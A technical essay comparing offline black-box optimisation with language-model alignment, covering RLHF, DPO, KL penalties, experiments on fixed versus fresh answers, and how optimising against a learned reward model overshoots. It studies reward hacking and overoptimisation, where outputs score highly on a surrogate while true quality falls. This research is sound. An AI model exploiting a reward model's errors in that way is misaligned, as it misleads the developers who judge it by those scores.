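# Offline black-box optimisation and conditional generation for steering language model behaviour

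## Background: scored outputs and surrogate rewards

Offline black-box optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function, using only a fixed collection of inputs that have already been scored. Engineers face this problem when they design proteins, materials or robots and cannot build and test every new idea. Steering a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) is a similar problem, in which the inputs are texts the model could write and each text's score measures how good it is. Trustworthy scores are slow to collect because somebody has to read each text carefully and judge it.

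### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learn" and "-ing" can be two separate tokens), and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until a special token ends the output. The probability of a complete output $y$, consisting of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as

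$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

If an output has three tokens, and their probabilities were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 when the software picked them, the output's probability is the product, 0.09. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over outputs. Steering the model means moving probability towards the outputs that people want.

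Pretraining sets this distribution first. Developers start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and change them step by step to raise the probability of each next token in an enormous body of text, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi$ over all the tokens. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of about 128,000. The resulting base model continues a text as similar texts on the internet do, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

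Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a good answer, and the training objective is still to raise the probability of the next token. After this step the model is likely to answer that the capital is Paris, which the base model could also have done but with lower probability.

### A function known only through measurements

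A black-box function is a function that people can evaluate but have no usable formula for. They put in $x$ and learn only $f(x)$. In protein design, for example, the input is a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a designer can write the chain as a string of letters. The output is a laboratory measurement of how well the protein does some job.

Green fluorescent protein, for example, is about 250 amino acids long, which allows $20^{250}$ possible sequences, or roughly $10^{325}$. Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, measured brightness for random mutants of three such proteins. They attached a DNA barcode to each mutant gene, grew the genes in bacteria, sorted the cells by how strongly they glowed green, and sequenced the barcodes to identify the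 bright mutants. They also joined a red fluorescent protein to each mutant, to check that a dim cell had a dim protein rather than very little of it. This yielded between 26,000 and 36,000 scored sequences for each protein. An earlier survey of the best-known version, from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*, covered 51,715. These datasets are large by laboratory standards, but they cover almost none of the possible sequences.

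The gap matters mainly because mutations interact. If each position in the chain affected brightness independently, about 5,000 measurements (20 amino acids at each of 250 positions) would be enough to predict the brightness of every sequence. But in the jellyfish protein, 21% of the measured variants differed in brightness by a factor of two or more from what adding up the effects of their single mutations would give. Words in a text interact too, so one extra "not" can turn a correct answer into a false one.

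### The offline problem

Suppose now that the laboratory has closed. What remains is an offline dataset of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a design that somebody tested and $y_i = f(x_i)$ is its measured score. The task is to find an $x$ for which $f(x)$ is high, without evaluating $f$ again. This is the offline problem as Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, state it for their collection of benchmark tasks, which range from DNA sequences to robot bodies. Getting one perfect design out of old data is very hard, so researchers usually let a method hand over a batch of candidates, which they score once, at the end. (The notation can confuse. In work on optimisation, $x$ is the candidate and $y$ is its score. In work on language models, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output.)

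*Design-Bench* argues that a method can beat the best design in its data because good designs often have parts, and the data may contain each good part without containing them all together. The paper illustrates this with a toy function of two numbers, $f(a, b) = -a^2 - b^2$, which is highest when both are zero. One example in the data might have a good $a$ and a bad $b$, while another has the reverse. A method that learns how each number contributes can combine the good values into a design better than any in the data. This depends on the parts contributing more or less separately, and the fluorescent proteins show that this is only partly true of real functions.

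The standard first step is to fit a surrogate, a learned model $\hat f_\phi$ that predicts the score of any input. It is typically a neural network, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, give the usual recipe, which is to choose the parameters that minimise the mean squared error on the dataset:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat f_\phi(x_i) - y_i \right)^2.$$

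Unlike the laboratory, the surrogate costs almost nothing to consult, so an optimiser can consult it as often as it likes. The simplest optimiser is gradient ascent. It starts from some design, computes the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest (the gradient), takes a small step that way, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \hat f_{\phi^*}(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In the toy problem, suppose that the surrogate has learned $f$ perfectly and that $\eta = 0.1$. Each step then shrinks both numbers by a fifth. Starting from $(3, 1)$, which scores $-10$, the first step reaches $(2.4, 0.8)$, and after ten steps the score is about $-0.12$. Protein sequences and texts consist of separate symbols, and nothing lies a tenth of the way from one letter to another, so for these the optimiser has to work on a numerical encoding of the sequence and translate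 the result back.

Real surrogates are imperfect. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that gradient ascent easily finds inputs with high predictions and poor true scores. One alternative to maximising the surrogate is to use the scored data for conditional generation, which samples from the distribution of designs given a high score.

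### What changes when testing is possible

In online optimisation, people test the designs the optimiser proposes, add the results to the dataset, and refit the surrogate before the next round of proposals. Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, used this loop to improve an enzyme. They allowed changes at five positions, which gives 3.2 million possible variants, and began by measuring 216 random ones. They fitted a model to those results, tested the 90 variants it proposed, then refitted it and tested a second batch of 90. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%, with only about 0.01% of the possible variants tested. None of the mutations in the best enzyme had looked especially promising on its own.

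The first batch of 90 is close to what an offline method would produce, since the model behind it had seen only the original 216 measurements. Going by the figures Yang and colleagues report, the best enzyme in that batch already gave a yield of about 86% of the wanted product. But finding it required testing the whole batch, and around two thirds of the proposals were no better than the best of the random starting variants, so having to choose a single proposal without testing the others would have been risky.

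The lack of feedback also changes how an optimiser should treat uncertainty. An online optimiser has good reason to propose designs whose scores are hard to predict, because a test will either find a high-scoring design or correct the surrogate. Kim and colleagues describe the offline case as a "zero-round" version of the same process. No test will correct a mistake, so they note that offline methods tend to stay where the data support the prediction.

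### Rewards learned from human comparisons

For language models, human judgement takes the place of laboratory tests. Beckham's introduction to offline optimisation, *reflecting on past work*, compares evaluating $f(x)$ to asking a human rater to assess $x$. The true reward of an output is the score that a full and correct evaluation would give it. A surrogate reward is a learned model that predicts the true reward, and people who work on language models usually call it a reward model.

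The usual way to build and use one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and sample pairs of answers from it. People then say which answer in each pair they prefer. The developers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ to these choices, typically by taking a copy of the language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which says that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

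$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples new answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty if the language model moves too far from its starting version, which is called the reference model.

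Unlike a brightness reading, a reward of this kind has no fixed zero. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every answer's reward would change none of the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore show which of two answers to the same prompt is better and by how much, but they don't by themselves establish that a reward of 4 on one prompt is as good as a reward of 4 on another.

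Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, because the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the trained model can serve as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

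Lambert describes how developers now combine RLHF, at this stage of training, with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so score new outputs with little effort. Human preferences remain the main signal for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or tact, and these cases most resemble protein design.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

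The penalty in RLHF needs a measure of how different two distributions are, and the standard choice is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: sample outcomes from the first distribution, work out for each one how many times more likely it is under the first distribution than under the second, and average the logarithm of that ratio. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ the formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

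Imagine a prompt with only two possible answers, one polite and one curt. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the steered model gives the polite one 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the steered model from the reference model is

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

The KL divergence would be 0 if the two models were identical. Swapping their order gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF normally puts the steered model first, which makes the divergence especially sensitive to outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. If the reference model had given the curt answer a probability of only 0.01 and steering had raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be about 1.61.

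With this measure, RLHF trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice the software samples outputs from the steered model and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying this price. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

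## Alignment as optimisation over a fixed set of scored outputs

RLHF already has the parts of an offline design problem. The table matches them one by one, with protein design as the example.

| Protein design | Aligning a language model |
|---|---|
| A protein, written as a string of amino acids | An output, written as a string of tokens |
| A laboratory measurement of brightness | A person's judgement of the output |
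| Records of the proteins that somebody has measured | Preference data: prompts, outputs and people's judgements of them |
| A surrogate that predicts brightness | A reward model that predicts the judgement |
| An optimiser that proposes new proteins | Training that makes high-reward outputs more likely |

Alignment is closest to offline black-box optimisation when every output has its own rating. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses records $(x_i, y_i, r_i)$, where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is an answer to it, and $r_i$ is a numerical rating, such as 1 for a user's thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Without the prompts, these records would have the same form as a laboratory's list of designs and measurements.

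Kim and colleagues connect offline optimisation to alignment in their 2026 review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The abstract lists "safe control of superintelligent systems" among the promising directions, and the last paragraph explains why. Reward models are uncertain, and training can exploit their mistakes. Researchers in offline optimisation have developed cautious methods for this problem, and Kim and colleagues expect these methods to help with language models too. They add that reward hacking, where outputs get a high surrogate reward but have a low true reward, could be catastrophic in a system more intelligent than people. They suggest this application as future work, and the review includes no language model experiments to support it.

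### Where the correspondence strains

A protein designer optimises one function, but aligning a language model means optimising a different function for each prompt, because the best answer depends on the prompt. Preference datasets often hold only two answers per prompt, too few to optimise each function separately, so training works only if what makes an answer good carries over from prompt to prompt. Richemond and colleagues class this as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), makes one choice (the answer) and receives one reward.

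Prompts also differ in difficulty, so a raw rating can mislead. The method that Richemond and colleagues propose, Direct Reward Optimisation, therefore learns a baseline $V(x)$ for each prompt together with the steered model $\pi$, by minimising the average of

$$\left( r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^2.$$

The best baseline is roughly the reference model's expected reward on that prompt, with extra weight on its better answers. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and half of the reference model's answers to a prompt would earn a thumbs-up. The baseline is then 0.62, and perfect training makes an approved answer 46% more likely. On an easy prompt, where 95% of answers would earn a thumbs-up, the baseline is 0.97 and an approved answer becomes only 3% more likely.

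Most preference data consist of comparisons, which need no baseline because both answers share a prompt. However, Richemond and colleagues point out that developers generally pay raters to compare answers, while users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during ordinary use. They also expect comparisons to become harder as models improve, because two strong answers take more effort to tell apart, whereas a protein's brightness doesn't become harder to measure as the proteins improve.

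Language models have one large advantage, which is that a pretrained model already writes fluent and mostly sensible text, so even a random sample is a plausible candidate. Kim and colleagues note that many offline design methods use fairly simple generative models, and that many gradient-based methods don't model which designs are realistic at all. Such an optimiser can easily drift towards sequences that would never fold into a working protein. Their review recommends pretrained protein models as a remedy, so the advantage of language models is a matter of degree and may shrink.

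Offline design and alignment also have different goals. A design project succeeds if one candidate in the final batch works, and the laboratory can discard the rest. A chatbot's users usually read a single sampled answer that nobody has tested, so the whole distribution over outputs matters, including bad answers that appear once in a thousand samples. The RLHF objective reflects this by averaging the reward over the model's outputs. Alignment also usually lacks the final round of measurements that offline design uses to reveal the surrogate's mistakes before anyone relies on a design.

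### Which alignment methods are offline

Language model researchers use "offline" in two ways. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies the original form of RLHF as online, because it trains on answers sampled from the current model, and DPO as offline, because it trains on fixed answers. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) instead cites OpenAI's 2022 work on RLHF as its example of the offline setting, because the preference dataset is fixed.

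In the design literature, a method is offline if nobody obtains new values of the true reward while the optimisation runs. The method can still generate new outputs. For example, a protein designer's optimiser may generate thousands of new sequences, and the problem stays offline as long as only the surrogate scores them.

**DPO on a fixed dataset** is offline in either sense, because training uses the probabilities the model assigns to answers in the dataset and never uses text the model generates during training.

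RLHF with a frozen reward model is also offline, although many papers call it online. The reward model scores fresh answers, but its scores all derive from the same old comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality. Passing data through a model can lose information about its source but can't add any, so sampling from the language model adds no information about what people prefer. For the same reason, a method that reweights the reward model's old training data to suit the current outputs, without collecting new labels, is still offline.

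**Repeated rounds of labelling** are online if people judge the new answers. The enzyme project had this form. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting new scores while the budget lasts, then using offline methods for the final choice. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes a limit of new rounds. People can label only what the model generates, so a good behaviour that it hardly ever shows may never receive a score. If a frozen model does the labelling instead, the process is offline, however many rounds it runs. In the common form of iterative DPO, for example, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model fitted to the original data picks the best and the worst, DPO trains on that pair, and the cycle starts again.

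**Reinforcement learning against a checker** is not offline. If a program can compare a model's answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, developers can get a true score for correctness whenever they want one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) formalises this setting with an algorithm that chooses each response based on earlier rewards, and measures the algorithm's data use by its number of reward queries.

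However, a checker can miss qualities that developers care about. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed multiple-choice questions from their training problems because a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning. They also removed proofs, which a program can't verify by matching final answers. If developers want sound reasoning but reward matching answers, the checker is itself a surrogate, and calling it more often gives no new information about the reasoning.

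**Fine-tuning on only the best-scored answers** is offline when the answers and the human judgements behind their scores are fixed. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to human comparisons, used it to score about 100,000 existing answers, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on only those that scored above average. This is optimisation in a weak sense, since the model learns to imitate the better answers and does not search beyond them.

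It was also doubtful whether filtering improved the model. GPT-4 gave the filtered model an average score of 6.05, compared with 6.45 for a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but human graders ranked the filtered model higher. RLHF scored 7.02 with GPT-4, and a model trained on all the answers with their scores attached did about as well. Filtering is no longer offline if developers first sample new answers and have people or a reliable checker score them.

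### What fixed answers cost

DPO and RLHF with a frozen reward model can start from the same comparisons. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether the two methods produce equally good models. They used four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and users' comparisons of chatbots. For each dataset they trained a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for the true reward, and used it to relabel all the pairs. The gold model had 11 billion parameters and compared two answers at a time.

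Tang and colleagues then ran two versions of the experiment. In the fixed-answer version, they trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on the relabelled pairs. In the fresh-answer version, they first fitted a surrogate of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label new pairs of answers that the language model generated throughout training. Both versions used the same loss function and no further labels from the gold model, so both were offline in the sense used here.

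Tang and colleagues plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. They measured win rate by using the gold model to compare each model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. In both versions, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At the same KL divergence, training on fresh answers generally gave a higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The comparison if anything favoured fixed answers, because they tried many training settings for fixed answers and only one for fresh answers.

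They then tested five explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** Fresh answers might simply include a wider range of text. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from a fresh-answer run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them as a fixed dataset. This helped little except on the chatbot comparisons, where the new model came close to the fresh-answer result. In their original order the same pairs would reproduce the fresh-answer run step by step, so it mattered that each batch came from the model as it was at that moment. Light shuffling did no harm.
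- **Quality.** The answers in the original datasets might have been too poor. But when Tang and colleagues took both answers in each pair from a finished fresh-answer model, which wrote much better ones, training on this fixed dataset improved the starting model only slightly.
- **Accuracy of judgement.** The separate surrogate did judge pairs more accurately than the language models trained on fixed answers. Among those language models, however, the better judges were not the better writers. The models trained on fresh answers judged the fixed pairs no better than chance and still wrote better answers.
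- **The loss function.** Tang and colleagues replaced the loss, which contrasts the two answers in a pair, with plain imitation of the preferred answer. The gap disappeared on the chatbot comparisons and remained elsewhere.
- **Size.** Language models of up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

They rejected all five as sufficient explanations, but the case against coverage is weaker than the case against the other four. With the imitation loss, the shuffled dataset did about as well as fresh answers, and on two of three datasets the gap between them also narrowed as the models grew. The only change that reliably helped fixed-answer training was taking at least one answer in each pair from the starting model, so that the data resembled what the model was already likely to write.

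These results are dated, since they come from small models of an older design. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, repeated the comparison a year later on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A copy of the model wrote the training answers, and they varied how often it received the latest parameters. A checker scored the answers to mathematics problems, and a frozen reward model scored the answers to everyday requests. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

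| Training | Mathematics (Math500), % correct | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2.0), % won |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, parameters updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, parameters updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, parameters updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The fixed answers here all came from the starting model, the source Tang and colleagues had found to work best, but training on them still fell well behind. In mathematics, however, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step.

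The results on everyday requests are the most relevant to the offline problem, because training used no new human judgements and the win rate over fixed answers still rose by 30 percentage points. The judge was a version of GPT-4, so some of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was smaller but still large, at more than 20 points.

### When fixed answers do better

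The quality of freshly sampled answers depends on the model that writes them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either fixed answers from a public dataset, written by other models, or on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the model in training, in this case at the start of the round. A frozen preference model labelled both kinds of data.

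In the first round, Llama 3's win rate rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own fresh answers and to 27.7% with fixed answers. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained more from fixed answers, which raised its win rate from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% for its own answers. After that round on fixed answers, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr's win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on fixed answers. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, did better with fixed answers in every comparison, but its win rates stayed around 5%, where a difference of a point or two means little.

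Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it first needs a varied dataset to learn what people prefer. Later it gains more from high-quality answers. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama 3, whose answers were better but less varied than those in the public dataset. In the first round, the Llama 3 dataset raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the public dataset. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on the public dataset, the Llama 3 dataset added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the public one.

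They also propose a test for choosing the training data. The preference model compares the model's own answers with the fixed ones, and developers train on whichever set wins more often. At the start, Llama 3's own answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the first-round results. However, the test can select the wrong data. After a first round on its own answers, Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons, but it still learned more from the fixed dataset. Under a different loss function, the test selected Llama 3's own answers after a round on fixed ones, but its win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on them.

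### Why fresh answers help without new information

The size of the gap is puzzling if fresh answers bring no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and optimising against it leads to the same language model as training directly on the comparisons, provided that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage, so the gap must arise because real training departs from these conditions.

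Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, and a limited dataset may be enough to learn that rule. The optimiser then only has to search the language models that do well under some simple rule, whereas training directly on the pairs means searching all possible language models, including many that fit the pairs for the wrong reasons. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

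Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, fitted a separate preference model and a DPO model to the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The separate model came closer to the preference probabilities of a gold reward model and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers. They also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels, which contain no pattern to learn. The DPO model memorised the labels completely, while the separate model did no better than guessing. The separate model's final layer turns the whole answer into a single number, whereas DPO can adjust the probability of every token, which gives it many more ways to memorise a dataset.

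If the separate model is what helps, its judgements might improve training even on fixed answers. In ordinary DPO, the target for each pair is certainty that the preferred answer is better. Zhang and colleagues replace it with

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the separate model's probability that this answer is better and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the original label. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, for example, the target is 0.85. A close call therefore pushes the language model less than a clear one. They call the method DP3O.

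In a controlled test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, scored by the gold model, DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%, DP3O 68.0%, and three rounds of iterative DPO 72.7%. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is generous, since DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The other half presumably depends on the fresh answers. The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this, because the surrogate had labelled its pairs and they still helped little.

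Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with some of the preference labels flipped. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 54.4%, behind DP3O at 59.6% but still ahead of DPO at 49.1%. With 45% flipped, DPO and DP3O reached 37.6% and 39.9%, while iterative DPO dropped every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. Its final gold reward was lower than that of the model it had started from. In each round the preference model, which was also fitted to the flipped labels, chose the best and worst of eight new answers, and DPO treated its choice as certain. More optimisation against a bad surrogate made the model worse, and a developer who saw only the surrogate's scores could have missed the decline.

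## How maximising a surrogate reward fails

A surrogate reward trained with nearly half of its labels flipped made the language model worse with every round of training. Bad labels are only one source of surrogate error, and the remedy depends on the kind of error. Chance error is random, as when a rater misreads an answer or the dataset happens to contain some unrepresentative examples. Extrapolation error arises when the surrogate scores outputs unlike those in its data, such as a 5,000-word answer when it was fitted to 200-word answers. Label error occurs when the scores in the data reward the wrong thing. If raters like confident answers whether or not they are true, a surrogate that predicts the ratings perfectly will reward confident falsehoods.

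### Chance error and the best of many estimates

Suppose that two answers both have a true reward of 5, and that the surrogate's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average. But an optimiser keeps the answer with the higher estimate, and that estimate is 6 unless both came out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore

$$0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 4 = 5.5.$$

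With ten such answers, the highest estimate averages 5.998, although no answer is better than 5. The errors cancel out on average, but selecting the highest estimate produces an overestimate.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ estimates for equally good answers is too high by an average of $1.54\sigma$ when $n = 10$, $2.51\sigma$ when $n = 100$ and $3.24\sigma$ when $n = 1{,}000$. For very large $n$, this average approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, a standard result that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its proofs.

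Real answers differ in quality, so some of the apparent advantage of the top answer is genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. Let $X$ be the true reward, with average $\mu$, and let the surrogate reward be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mu + (\hat x - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

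When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any apparent gain is real. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the answer with the highest surrogate score out of 100 scores about 3.5 above average on the surrogate, but its true reward is only about 1.8 above average. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The true reward keeps rising even as the overestimate grows, so normally distributed noise makes results fall short of their surrogate scores but never makes further optimisation harmful. Noise with a different distribution could have worse effects.

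More data reduces chance error. For example, averaging four independent ratings of each answer halves the standard deviation of the noise. Querying the same frozen surrogate four times doesn't reduce the error, because it returns the same number each time. Conservatism helps when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. By the formula above, an answer with an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 2 has an expected true reward of 1. An answer with a lower estimate of 2 but a noise variance of only 0.25 has an expected true reward of 1.6, so it is the better choice.

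### Extrapolation error and the thin region of valid designs

Almost all random amino-acid strings make useless proteins, almost all random pixel grids look like static, and almost all random token strings are gibberish. Valid designs occupy a thin region of an enormous space, and the data come from inside that region, but the surrogate returns a score for any input.

An image classifier illustrates this failure. It takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each category, and a good one recognises cats in new photographs very reliably. If we start from random static and use gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", that probability soon approaches 1, but a person still sees static or, at best, odd scraps of texture. The classifier was trained only to tell photographs of cats from photographs of other things, so nothing in the data required it to give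 static a low probability of being a cat.

Gradient ascent runs into such errors even though the classifier makes very few of them on photographs, and a calculation shows why this has little to do with luck. Suppose that a design consists of 1,001 numbers. Valid designs differ only in the first number, and the true reward rises by 1 for each unit increase in it. The other thousand numbers are zero in every valid design, so the data contain no information about how changing them affects the reward, and the surrogate's slope along each one is an arbitrary result of training. Let each of these slopes be 0.1, a tenth of the true slope along the first number.

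Gradient ascent changes each number in proportion to its slope. A step that adds 1 to the first number therefore adds 0.1 to each of the others, and the surrogate predicts a gain of

$$1 \times 1 + 1000 \times (0.1 \times 0.1) = 11.$$

At most 1 of those 11 points is real. The design has also moved about three times as far out of the valid region as along it, and outside that region the true reward may collapse. Each accidental slope is small, but the optimiser follows a thousand of them at once. Testing the surrogate on more valid designs would not have revealed the problem.

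A language model has some protection, because the reference model already writes fluent text. But some fluent outputs are rare, and the surrogate may be badly wrong about them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reference model produces a good output (true reward 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) with probability 49% each, and a bad one (0.4) with probability 2%. The surrogate reward is a weighted sum of the true reward (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%). If this feature is 1 for the bad output and 0 for the other two, the surrogate rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

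This surrogate works well on ordinary outputs. It ranks the good output above the mediocre one, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.82 over the reference model's outputs. To get the steered model, we multiply each output's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the surrogate reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

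| Optimisation | Probability of the bad output | Average surrogate reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Gentle optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the mediocre output to the good one. Once the mediocre output has almost no probability left, the only way to raise the surrogate reward further is to produce the bad output more often.

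More data reduces extrapolation error only if it covers the outputs the optimiser reaches. A better surrogate may remain accurate further from its data. Conservative methods address this error directly by lowering the surrogate reward, or limiting its use, where data are scarce.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each surrogate and tracked the gold reward.

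This design rules out label error, because the gold model defines what is good. It also removes rating noise, because the gold model's scores are consistent. If the gold reward falls, the cause must be what the surrogate learned from correct labels.

The gold reward did fall, after an initial rise, under both of the optimisation methods they tried. One was best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest surrogate reward. The other was reinforcement learning. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted the gold reward were

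$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

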